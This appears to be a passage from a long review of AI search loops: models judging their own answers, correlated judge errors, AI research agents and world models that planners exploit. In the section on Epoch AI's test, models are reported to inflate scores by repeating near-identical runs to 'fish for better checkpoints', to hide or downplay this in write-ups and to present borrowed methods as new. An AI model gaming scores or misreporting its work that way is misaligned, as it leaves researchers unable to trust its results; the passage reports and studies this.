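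GPT-5.4 showed a similar difference when asked about the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Partial knowledge may be enough to recognise an answer but not to recall it, much as a multiple-choice question is easier than an open one.

However, the researchers supplied those wrong scores. In a search loop, the wrong candidates come from the model itself, so it is more likely to find them plausible. Song and colleagues used the models' own answers, which may be one reason they found almost no gap.

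### Comparing answers, combining judges and training graders

A model can judge its own answers much more accurately with more computation and a better procedure. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 answers to each question and judged the promising ones 50 times each. Before each judgement, the model rewrote the answer as a theorem with separate supporting steps, which made errors easier to find. If the top answers had similar scores but disagreed, the model compared them in pairs, looking for where their reasoning diverged and deciding which was right.

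On 15 problems from the AIME, a hard school mathematics contest, Gemini solved one with a single attempt, four by majority vote and eight by judging its own answers. For one of the problems, only one of Gemini's 200 answers was correct, while 124 gave the same wrong number. The correct answer passed 98% of its checks, and the common wrong one passed 36%.

Without direct comparison of answers, self-judgement solved 457 of 500 mathematics problems, slightly fewer than the 460 solved by majority vote. Adding direct comparison raised the total to 467. When two answers disagree, at least one is wrong, and the step where they diverge is a good place to look for an error.

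These scores come from single runs because the full procedure would cost about $650 per question. Quick preliminary checks reduced the cost to about $200. Simpler judging was much less reliable. When Zhao and colleagues asked other models, one answer at a time, about answers that had proved hard to judge, GPT-4o recognised only 31% of the wrong ones and OpenAI's o1-preview recognised 69%.

Combining several weak judges can also help. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built a system called Weaver from 33 open models. They use "gap" in a different sense, for the share of questions on which the generator writes a correct answer but the system fails to select it. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. The average results were:

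| Way of choosing an answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Average score from ten highly ranked judges | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect judge | 91.9% |

Weaver did much better than the plain average because it gives more weight to judges it estimates to be more accurate. It estimates accuracy mostly from how often the judges agree, and needs known answers for only about 1% of the questions. If two judges make unrelated mistakes, they agree more often than chance only when both can tell right answers from wrong ones. The method therefore works less well when judges make the same mistakes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding judges brought smaller and smaller gains, which they attribute to the judges having similar biases on hard questions.

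Another approach is to train the judge. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade proofs written in ordinary language. Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the grader learned to match their scores. But it could receive full reward for giving a bad proof the right score even if the flaw it reported was made up. The team therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real, and included its verdicts in the grader's reward.

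They then trained a prover on the grader's scores. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, the prover tended to call its proof correct even when the grader easily found flaws. The team added a reward for accurate self-assessment, so that the prover received a higher reward for reporting an error than for calling a flawed proof correct.

As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to detect, and the grader needed new examples to learn from. The team had the grader examine each new proof many times and used further checks to confirm any flaws it reported. A proof with confirmed flaws received a low score, and a proof with none counted as correct. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels completely replaced human ones.

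The final model wrote proofs and judged them. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs and examined each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs to fix the flaws it had found, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 examinations. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an American university contest, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human scored 90.

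Mathematicians graded the final proofs, so the results do not depend on the model's assessment of its own work. Shao and colleagues also report that the model usually found the real flaws in the proofs it failed to complete. However, it had learned to judge proofs from human grades, so some of the skill it used during the search came from people.

General-purpose models can also grade proofs, but their accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with smaller open models. The smaller models were at most about 10% less accurate, but their verdicts were less consistent and they accepted flawed proofs more often. One prompt reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3% because it made the model reject too many correct proofs.

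### When generator and judge share errors

A judge's average accuracy can hide the mistakes that matter most. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. Judge A accepts all 800 correct answers, but it also accepts 100 of the 200 wrong ones because it shares the misconceptions behind them. Judge B makes random mistakes, rejecting 20% of the correct answers and accepting 20% of the wrong ones. If an answer must pass every check, the results are:

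| | Judge A (shared errors) | Judge B (random errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers judged correctly | 90% | 80% |
| Accepted answers that are correct, after one check | 88.9% | 94.1% |
| Accepted answers that are correct, after three checks | 88.9% | 99.6% |

Judge B is less accurate on average but more useful. Over three checks it rejects about half of the correct answers, but a search loop can make up for that by sampling more. Repeating Judge A's checks doesn't help, because it approves the same 100 wrong answers every time.

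*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses such repeated checks mathematically and concludes that people should test a judge on mistakes from the generator it is paired with. A judge that does well on errors from other sources may still miss the ones that generator tends to make.

When a model judges its own answers, it seems to repeat the errors it made in writing them. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than wrong answers from other models, even though the researchers hid who wrote each answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models also often fail to correct errors in their own output that they can correct in text from someone else. Presenting an answer as someone else's might fix this failure to correct, but it can't remove a misconception that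 makes the answer look right whoever wrote it.

A different model may not be an independent judge either. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes, and so do models that are individually more accurate. On the legal benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting could not identify which one.

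Looking inside the models has not solved the problem so far. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), two models judged the same claims, and both accepted 13.3% of the false ones. That share fell to 9.1% when detectors that read the models' internal activity replaced the written verdicts. The improvement came from better accuracy, though, and the detectors' errors overlapped at least as much as those of the written verdicts.

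Stronger generators may make shared errors harder to remove. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) found that a fixed judge missed a larger share of errors as the generator improved. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. The proposed explanation is that a stronger model makes fewer careless slips, so a larger share of its remaining errors comes from deeper misunderstandings. The study used older models, so it doesn't show whether the pattern holds for newer ones.

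### More competence or more confidence

A language model can do better by judging several of its own attempts than by answering once, even without an outside evaluator. The checking must involve something that the first attempt did not, such as substituting an answer back into an equation or comparing two conflicting arguments. The attempts must also differ enough for a correct answer to appear among them.

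If the model lacks a fact or has learned a false one, further judging mostly makes it more confident. In *The Future of Facts*, longer reasoning made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false factual statements, but changed their overall accuracy as judges little. Open models that had learned a new answer to replace an old one usually gave the new answer when asked, but still accepted the old one as true.

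Training a model on answers that it has approved can have a similar effect. Song and colleagues did this repeatedly with school mathematics problems, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. Accuracy in single attempts rose, but coverage over many attempts fell. They suggest that the models failed to recognise some rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones. A later search with these models would have fewer correct answers to find, even with a perfect evaluator.

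## AI and systems research: results that are measurable but costly to measure

An experiment can correct a language model's confident but mistaken judgment of its own work. In much of computer science, experiments produce a number, such as a program's running time or a trained model's accuracy, which a search loop can use as a score. But a loop needs many experiments, and each can take anywhere from seconds to weeks.

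### Tuning computer systems against simulators

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, ran search loops on 11 problems in computer systems, the field in which AlphaEvolve had improved Google's data centres. They mainly used OpenEvolve and scored most programs in simulators. The model calls for each problem cost at most $20, and each search took 40 minutes to 12 hours. A researcher also spent a few hours to a few days setting up each problem.

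One problem was to finish a job on rented cloud machines by its deadline for as little money as possible. Cloud companies rent out spare machines, called spot instances, for 60% to 90% less than ordinary ones, but can take them back at any moment. Each move to a new machine adds set-up time.

The best published policy, Uniform Progress, came from an award-winning 2024 paper. It compares the job's progress with a steady pace. If a job needs 10 hours of computing and is due in 20, the steady pace is half an hour of work per hour. When the job falls behind, the policy takes any spot machine on offer, or an ordinary one if there are none. A run of short-lived spot machines can put the job further behind. If set-up takes 12 minutes and the company reclaims the machine after 15, the job gains only three minutes of work.

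The loop started from a simpler policy and ran for 400 rounds over five hours. The simulator replayed records of when spot machines had been available, and a program counted only if it met every deadline. The best program, from round 389, saved on average 7% more than Uniform Progress, and up to 16.7% more on individual records. The search used only 30% of the records. The final test used the full set, which apparently included those 30%, so the average may slightly overstate the improvement.

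The evolved policy tracks how stable the spot machines have been recently. It uses them when they seem likely to last, waits when they don't and there is time to spare, and switches to ordinary machines when the deadline gets close. The loop had added availability tracking by about round 90 and an adjustable safety margin by round 180, but it added selective waiting only in the final version. Each round took about 45 seconds and cost about five cents, so it was practical to run hundreds of rounds that led nowhere.

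Other results were mixed. The loop found a routine for spreading a language model's work across processors that ran in 3.7 milliseconds, compared with 19.6 for an AI company's unpublished version. That is a fivefold gain, although the paper's summary table lists only a twofold one. On a transaction-scheduling problem, the loop only rediscovered the best published algorithm, which the model had probably seen in training. A 12-hour search for better ways to compress a model's weights produced a method whose predictions were 14.2% worse than those of the existing one.

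The group's follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested three loops with two models on ten problems, nine of them from the first study. Each combination had three runs of 100 rounds. On the spot-machine problem, OpenEvolve's policies cost an average of 112.7 with GPT-5 and 107.4 with Gemini 3 Pro, both worse than the human policy's 101.7. Another loop, GEPA, averaged 99.1 and 95.7 with the same models, both better than the human policy. The original 7% gain therefore depended on the set-up, and perhaps on luck. No loop improved on the human design for sending data cheaply between clouds.

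In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng and colleagues say the method suits problems where the code to be changed is small and separate from the rest of the system, as in a scheduler or a load balancer. It is a poor fit for rules that many machines must follow together, such as the protocols that keep copies of a database consistent. It should also be easy to tell which of two programs is better and whether both still do the same job. For a scheduler, that means checking that every task gets done. Someone has to write that check, because without it the search can produce a program like the scheduling program that dropped nearly all its transactions.

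Search loops also need tests to be fast and cheap. A search may need hundreds or thousands of tests, so if each takes many hours and costs hundreds of dollars, the whole search could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### Cheaper proposals do not make tests cheaper

Proposals cost money as well as tests, but they have become cheaper. In *LEVI*, Tanveer describes a loop in which a small model with 30 billion parameters writes most of the edits and a larger one occasionally proposes a new approach. Small models tend to produce similar programs, so LEVI preserves variety by sorting programs by code structure and by which test cases they handle well. On seven of the Berkeley group's problems, it averaged 76.5 points, against 71.9 for the next-best loop. It cost $4.50 on most problems, compared with $15 to $30 for the other loops.

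Those comparisons mixed different models and budgets, so Tanveer also gave three loops the same small model and 750 working programs each. On the spot-machine problem, LEVI finished only slightly ahead of OpenEvolve, with 44.9 points to 43.2. But LEVI came close to its best score after about 50 programs, while OpenEvolve needed more than 600 to reach a similar level.

Tanveer points out that the saving from cheap models depends on fast tests. Suppose a proposal costs 5 cents and a test costs 1 cent. Making proposals ten times cheaper reduces the cost of each trial from 6 cents to 1.5. If the test costs $1,000, the same change saves almost nothing, and it makes more sense to pay for the best available model so that fewer tests are wasted. A design like LEVI's could still help if it reaches a good result in fewer tests.

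### What a fixed budget buys

A loop with $10,000 to spend on tests can run a million if each costs one cent, but only ten if each costs $1,000. If one candidate in 1,000 is an improvement, a million tests will find about 1,000 improvements, while ten tests have about a 1% chance of finding any.

Loops whose tests take more resources therefore need better models, because they can run fewer tests. For an even chance of at least one success in a million tests, the model must produce a good candidate about once in 1.4 million attempts. With only ten tests, it must do so about once in 15 attempts, a success rate nearly 100,000 times as high. A loop that can run many tests can do far better than its model does alone, but when it can run only a few, the model's own ability matters almost as much as it would without a loop.

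Noise makes expensive tests even less useful. Suppose a new training method improves accuracy by 1 percentage point on average, and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. If a researcher runs the old and new methods once each, the new one will look worse 24% of the time. Running each method five times lowers that chance to about 6%. Those ten runs use the whole $10,000 at $1,000 per run, but only ten cents at one cent per run.

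Researchers often save money by testing ideas on a smaller model or less data. If a small test costs $10, the budget covers 1,000 candidates instead of ten. But an idea that works at small scale may not work at full scale. Suppose small-scale and full-scale results are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5. The winner of 1,000 small tests will then be on average 1.6 standard deviations better than a typical candidate at full scale, only slightly more than the 1.5 expected from the best of ten full tests. If the correlation is only 0.3, the figure falls to about 1.0, and the ten full tests are the better choice.

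Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with rough estimates and moving through more detailed simulators to the real system. AlphaEvolve's staged evaluator works similarly. This saves a lot of money when the early stages rarely reject good ideas, but researchers can learn how often that happens only by running full tests on some of the rejected candidates.

One experiment on a large model may cost more than $10,000. OpenRSI, a project that turns AI model development into tests for agents, lists 18,432 processor-hours on NVIDIA H100s for one run of a task about training a model from scratch. At $2 per processor-hour, that would cost about $37,000.

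### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of whether models can make discoveries under these conditions. The research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, write code, run experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

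Epoch AI compared the two models' methods with a strong existing one and with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself using its previous mistakes. SDPO came out too late for either model to have seen it in training. The models only had to find a method that improved results as much as SDPO, not rediscover SDPO.

Neither method came close to SDPO's gain over the existing method. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of that gain, but it slowed training considerably. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time, the legitimate part of Sol's method achieved only 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol could see. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

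When they struggled to make progress, both models inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. Transcripts show that both recognised that this would happen. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning better saved versions of the trained model. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

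The write-ups also described the methods at length as though they were new and effective, and barely mentioned the earlier work behind them. A researcher would have to check every claim, which adds human time to the resources each experiment requires.

Epoch AI then tested newer models that had probably learned about SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score, with a method derived from a partial version of SDPO. Its write-up didn't mention SDPO, although it had searched the provided code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO, abandoned it after several failed experiments and submitted a method whose main new idea contributed little. Fable 5 also fell short of the original result when given the text of the SDPO paper. These models already had the idea, so the shortfall must have come from how they implemented it.

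The test covers one technique, and the comparison favours the human researchers because Epoch AI chose a method already known to work. Many human projects with the same budget would also find nothing. Owen and Bye also note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions that, unlike Epoch AI's test, had no number for a successful method to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 to write a conference paper on each. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables meets data unlike its training data. The agents had six days,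 $3,000 for model calls and a separate budget for processors. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the results.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started well, with ideas close to those the authors had first considered, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the study of personas, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other, it tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would, which Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called "a huge leap".

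Small tests cost less but miss modest effects, so an agent that treats their failures as final will discard good ideas. Both agents could have afforded larger tests, since each finished with more than half of its budget for model calls unspent. In this case, the agents were limited by their judgement about what to test and when to stop, rather than by their budget.

A separate copy of the model reviewed each draft the agents wrote and never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews found many of the faults that the authors later raised, but they listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it, which would make AI reviews useful as a score for training. They can't confirm this because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected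 everything would have looked just as accurate.

The agents did all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, the agents also gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating.

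The scores are rough because there were only two papers, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written them. But the failures don't seem specific to one system, since GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all of them when the researchers repeated one of the projects with different software.

### Whether the gap is growing

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks. They cite the two rejected papers, which come from a study all three co-wrote.

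Other evidence suggests a gap between how well AI does on tasks with a fixed score and how well it does on real work. Kirgis and colleagues list several AI research tasks with a fixed score, such as making a small language model train faster, on which agents have beaten human experts. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real, non-research tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

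Even when agents improve a score, the changes may be minor. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* discusses autoresearch, a loop by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small model. Karpathy called the improvements real but not novel. They included adjusted constants and changes to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. A gain from a new seed is probably luck and unlikely to carry over to another model.

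These results show that a gap exists, but not that it is growing. Testing that would require giving older and newer models the same open-ended tasks and comparing their progress with progress on verifiable ones. Open-ended ability may be rising quickly too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by the evaluation group METR, concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

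The line between the two kinds of task is also less clear than the claim implies. Epoch AI's task had a numerical score, yet the models failed at it, probably in part because each experiment was expensive and noisy and the task needed a new idea. In mathematics, models disproved the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, where the final answer could be checked but no known score measured progress towards it. Tasks differ separately in whether a result can be checked, how much each check costs and whether the score reflects partial progress, and a model can do well or badly on each combination.

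Kirgis and colleagues plan to run their test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. If newer models keep improving on scored tasks but still abandon good ideas after one small experiment, the evidence that the gap is widening will be much stronger.

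## Learned world models that score actions before they are taken

A search loop can run a bad program and discard it, wasting only some computing time. Many actions are harder to undo, such as a web agent placing an order or sending a message, or a robot arm knocking a glass off a table. A loop can compare such actions before taking any of them if it has a world model, a learned model that predicts what an action will lead to. The loop scores the predicted outcomes and carries out only the action that scores best.

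Engineers hand-coded the simulators that scored cloud-scheduling policies. A world model learns from recordings instead, so it can predict events that are hard to program, such as a cup tipping when a gripper touches its rim. But when its predictions are wrong, the loop's scores are wrong too.

### Planning the movements of a robot arm

Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting hidden parts of each clip. It predicted features, which are numbers that summarise each patch of an image, so it could ignore details such as the exact position of every leaf.

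Internet video doesn't show what a robot's commands do, so in *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a second network on just under 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people were steering. This network predicts the features of the next image from the current image's features, the arm's position and a proposed movement.

To set a task, a person supplies a photograph of the result, for example a cup standing in a new place. The loop then chooses a movement as follows:

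1. It draws 800 candidate movements at random.
2. The network predicts the features of the image that would follow each one.
3. The loop scores each candidate by how far the predicted features are from those of the photograph.
4. It draws 800 new candidates from around the best ones, and repeats this for ten rounds.
5. The arm makes the movement on which the search has settled, the camera takes a new picture, and the loop plans again.

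When the loop plans several movements ahead, each candidate is a sequence of movements, and the arm still makes only the first before the loop plans again. The loop uses no language model. The candidates start as random numbers, so nearly all the system's knowledge of the task is in the evaluator.

Planning again after every movement corrects some of the network's errors. In one test, the predicted distance to the goal was smallest for a movement about half as long as the correct one, but the arm could cover the rest on its next move.

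Assran and colleagues tested the system in two labs that did not appear in the robot data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that learned to imitate demonstrations and produces movements directly:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with planning | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
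| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Planning was also much faster with predicted features than with generated video. The loop tested 8,000 movements in 16 seconds on one graphics processor. With Cosmos, a model that generates video, it took four minutes to test 800 movements, and the arm never completed a pick-and-place task.

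The distance to the photograph gives partial credit, but it can mislead the search. To move a cup, the arm must first fetch it, which may take the arm further from its position in the photograph. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers therefore supplied two extra photographs, one of the arm holding the object and one of the object near its destination. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

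Meta's larger successor works from the final photograph alone. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. On a real arm, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50% and completed pick-and-place in 27%. Planning took several seconds on multiple processors. The set-up differed from the 2025 tests, so the lower pick-and-place figure doesn't show that the new model is worse. However, the extra photographs in the 2025 tests probably accounted for much of the earlier model's success.

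### Predicting what a click will do

A language model can serve as a world model for the web because it has learned from text about many websites. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built such a system, WebDreamer, in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* GPT-4o proposes several actions for the current page, such as clicking a link, and drops the irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, it writes a short description of how the page would change, then rates the predicted result as completing the task (1), on track (0.5) or wrong (0). The system averages several ratings for each action, carries out the action with the highest average and looks at the real page before it chooses again.

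An agent can also search by actually clicking, then going back to try something else. Gu and colleagues could compare WebDreamer with this method only on VisualWebArena, a benchmark whose websites run on the researchers' own machines, because the search resets a site whenever it goes back. The ranges below cover three sites:

| | Tasks solved | Actions per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
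| Acting directly | 17.6% | 3.4–5.1 | 68–88 |
| Searching with real clicks | 26.2% | 9.9–13.6 | 749–972 |
| WebDreamer | 23.6% | 4.1–5.2 | 179–234 |

Searching with real clicks solved slightly more tasks than WebDreamer but took about four times as long. On 100 tasks on real websites, where that search wasn't possible, WebDreamer solved 37%, compared with 26% for acting directly.

WebDreamer worked best when it looked only one action ahead. When it looked two or three ahead, the model tended to propose actions that the predicted page did not offer, so every path looked promising. In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) likewise found that language models predict the next state well, but their predictions get rapidly worse over a full procedure.

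In WebDreamer, GPT-4o proposes the actions, predicts their results and rates them, so the system may have the same problem as a model that judges its own answers. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested for this problem in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks in which software can calculate the best action. They gave three open models 1,590 decisions with four options each. Accuracy rose by 8 to 11 percentage points when a model saw the true result of every option, but changed by −1.2 to +0.1 points when it saw its own predictions.

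A wrong prediction can make a useless action score higher than a useful one. In one case, an agent was already standing at a bin that held the CD it needed, but its model predicted that going to the bin would reveal the CD, so that move scored higher than picking the CD up. In the real game, the move would have returned "Nothing happens." Predictions from a stronger model did help, raising the smallest model's accuracy by 5 points.

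Over whole games, though, self-prediction raised one model's success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, about as much as seeing the true results did. A note that only repeated what the agent had seen earlier at each place produced two-thirds of that gain. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reminding the model of earlier observations when it chooses an action. Gu and colleagues found that WebDreamer did much worse without its predictions, but removing them also removed the text about each option, so that test can't separate the effect of prediction from the effect of reminders.

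### Why games were easier

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes DeepMind's MuZero, which combined the search of AlphaZero, on which AlphaProof is also based, with a model learned through play. AlphaZero searched using the actual rules of the game, while MuZero learned to predict only what the search needed: the reward, the likely final result and the moves worth trying. It played Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level and beat the previous best results on Atari video games.

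Games end with a known score, so nobody has to judge whether a predicted position resembles success. They also allow almost unlimited practice. If MuZero's model wrongly predicts that a sacrifice wins, the search will choose it, the program will lose, and the next round of training will correct the prediction. A web agent can't place thousands of bad orders to learn what an order button does, and practicing with a robot takes time and can break things.

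### Plans that exploit the predictor

A learned world model can predict a good outcome for an action because the action is good or because the model overestimates it. Model exploitation occurs when the search selects actions that the model overestimates. Search loops exploit faulty test suites in a similar way, but the world model's error is learned rather than written by a person.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested a planner on Wall, a simulated task in which an agent must pass through a door to reach a goal in another room. The planner refined its action sequences over 30 rounds, much as V-JEPA 2's does, and the researchers carried out the current plan after every round on 148 problems. The plan solved 56% of them after 11 rounds but only 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept falling. The final plan failed on 52% of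 the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

The cause was an error in the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the positions stored with the images recorded only one. The model therefore underestimated how far actions would move the agent, and the search found plans with oversized actions that were perfect according to the model's predictions. The model's error on ordinary test data was normal, so a standard check would not have revealed the problem.

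Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems already solved, and in the other six it failed on at most 8%.

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found that plans in the strategy game Diplomacy looked more successful when a language model simulated them than they were in the real game, if the model did not know the other players' moves.

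Looking further ahead makes exploitation worse, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction and errors build up. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calculates how far ahead a planner can safely look. Let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for what happens one step ahead. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the user can tolerate the model getting two strategies the wrong way round as long as the error is no larger than ε. The safe horizon, in steps, is

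H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With ε = 1, the planner can safely look 11 steps ahead when δ = 0.01 and 101 steps ahead when δ = 0.0001, so a model 100 times as accurate is safe for only about nine times as many steps. This is a worst-case guarantee, and many planners can look further without problems.

### How well the remedies work

Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on the Wall task. The figures show how many problems the planner solved with a single plan, without a chance to correct it:

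| Change to the planner or model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (30 rounds of search) | 39% |
| Three times as many candidates | 45% |
| Actions limited to the range in the training data | 52% |
| Search stopped early | 56% |
| Penalty where five models disagree | 61% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| World model retrained on corrected positions | 82% |

Limiting the actions excluded the most extreme plans but slightly reduced success on two other tasks. In those tasks, ordinary actions could also combine into a sequence that the model mispredicted. Penalising uncertainty, measured by how much several models disagree, works only when the models make different errors. All five models may have learned from the same faulty positions, which would explain why the penalty helped only partly.

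The round-trip check uses a small extra network to estimate what movement would lead from one predicted state to the next. If the plan contains a different movement, the plan's score gets worse. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time in these tests. It brought no significant gain where the planner rarely exploited the model, and in one such case success fell from 67% to 52%.

Replanning also helped a lot on Wall. With shorter searches and a second plan that started where the first had ended, the ordinary planner solved 88% of the problems, and adding the check raised this only to 89%. On a task where a robot arm moved a cube, replanning raised success only from 64% to 70%, and adding the check brought it to 81%. Replanning corrects a mistake only after the action has happened, so it can't help with actions that can't be undone, such as a purchase.

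A planner can also avoid unfamiliar situations by staying close to actions that an existing controller would take. *Back on Track* (2026) reports that this reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it. *CriticJEPA* (2026) argues for using world models to judge plans from another source, with only short corrections, instead of searching freely for whatever scores best.

Training a model on longer predictions can extend its useful range. Zholus and colleagues had a simulated arm reach for a point behind an obstacle. When the models were trained on only two steps of their own predictions, small ones often beat larger ones. After a final stage of training on ten steps, results improved steadily with training compute, although small models still left the arm stuck on the wrong side of the obstacle.

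*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) takes another approach, closer to how MuZero was trained. It proposes retraining the world model on the action sequences that the planner produces, so that the model learns about the situations that planning leads to.

*Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) tested a method that uses practice to learn which intermediate goals a real robot arm can reach. On six hard tasks, the method succeeded in 26 of 120 trials before practice and 64 after 360 practice episodes. A version of V-JEPA 2's planner that learned differently from the same number of episodes succeeded in 24. When a cup blocked a drawer, for example, the new method moved the cup first and succeeded in 12 of 20 trials, compared with 3 for the V-JEPA 2 planner.

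### Testing robot policies in generated video

A world model can also test a complete robot policy, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The policy receives generated video instead of a real camera feed, and a person or another model judges whether it completed the task. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that such tests ranked policies in the right order, although the video model had trouble generating realistic contact between objects.

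In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) checked this approach against more than 1,600 trials on real robots. They adapted Google's video model Veo to follow robot movements and used it to test eight versions of a policy on five tasks. The video tests ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. The tests also correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce the policy's performance more than a new background would.

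The researchers then edited hazards into the starting images. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close the laptop. The same policy did both in real tests with props. Each generated episode lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

Later work reports even closer agreement. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies over 90 sessions each, with GPT-5 judging the generated videos, and found a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rates rise and fall exactly in line, but not that they are equal. If three policies succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time and the video model predicts 10%, 20% and 30%, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is half the true rate.

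Some video models make policies look better than they are, often because they show a failed grasp as a success. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured this against a conventional simulator. For a policy that never succeeded, the trend in the ordinary video model's predictions implied a success rate of about 9%. Training the model further so that its video followed the robot's actions more closely cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1.

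Video models produce each clip by removing noise in a series of steps, and using fewer steps to save computing time can reverse a ranking of robot policies. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) found that with only two steps, some video models ranked the robot policy Octo above OpenVLA, which does better in reality.

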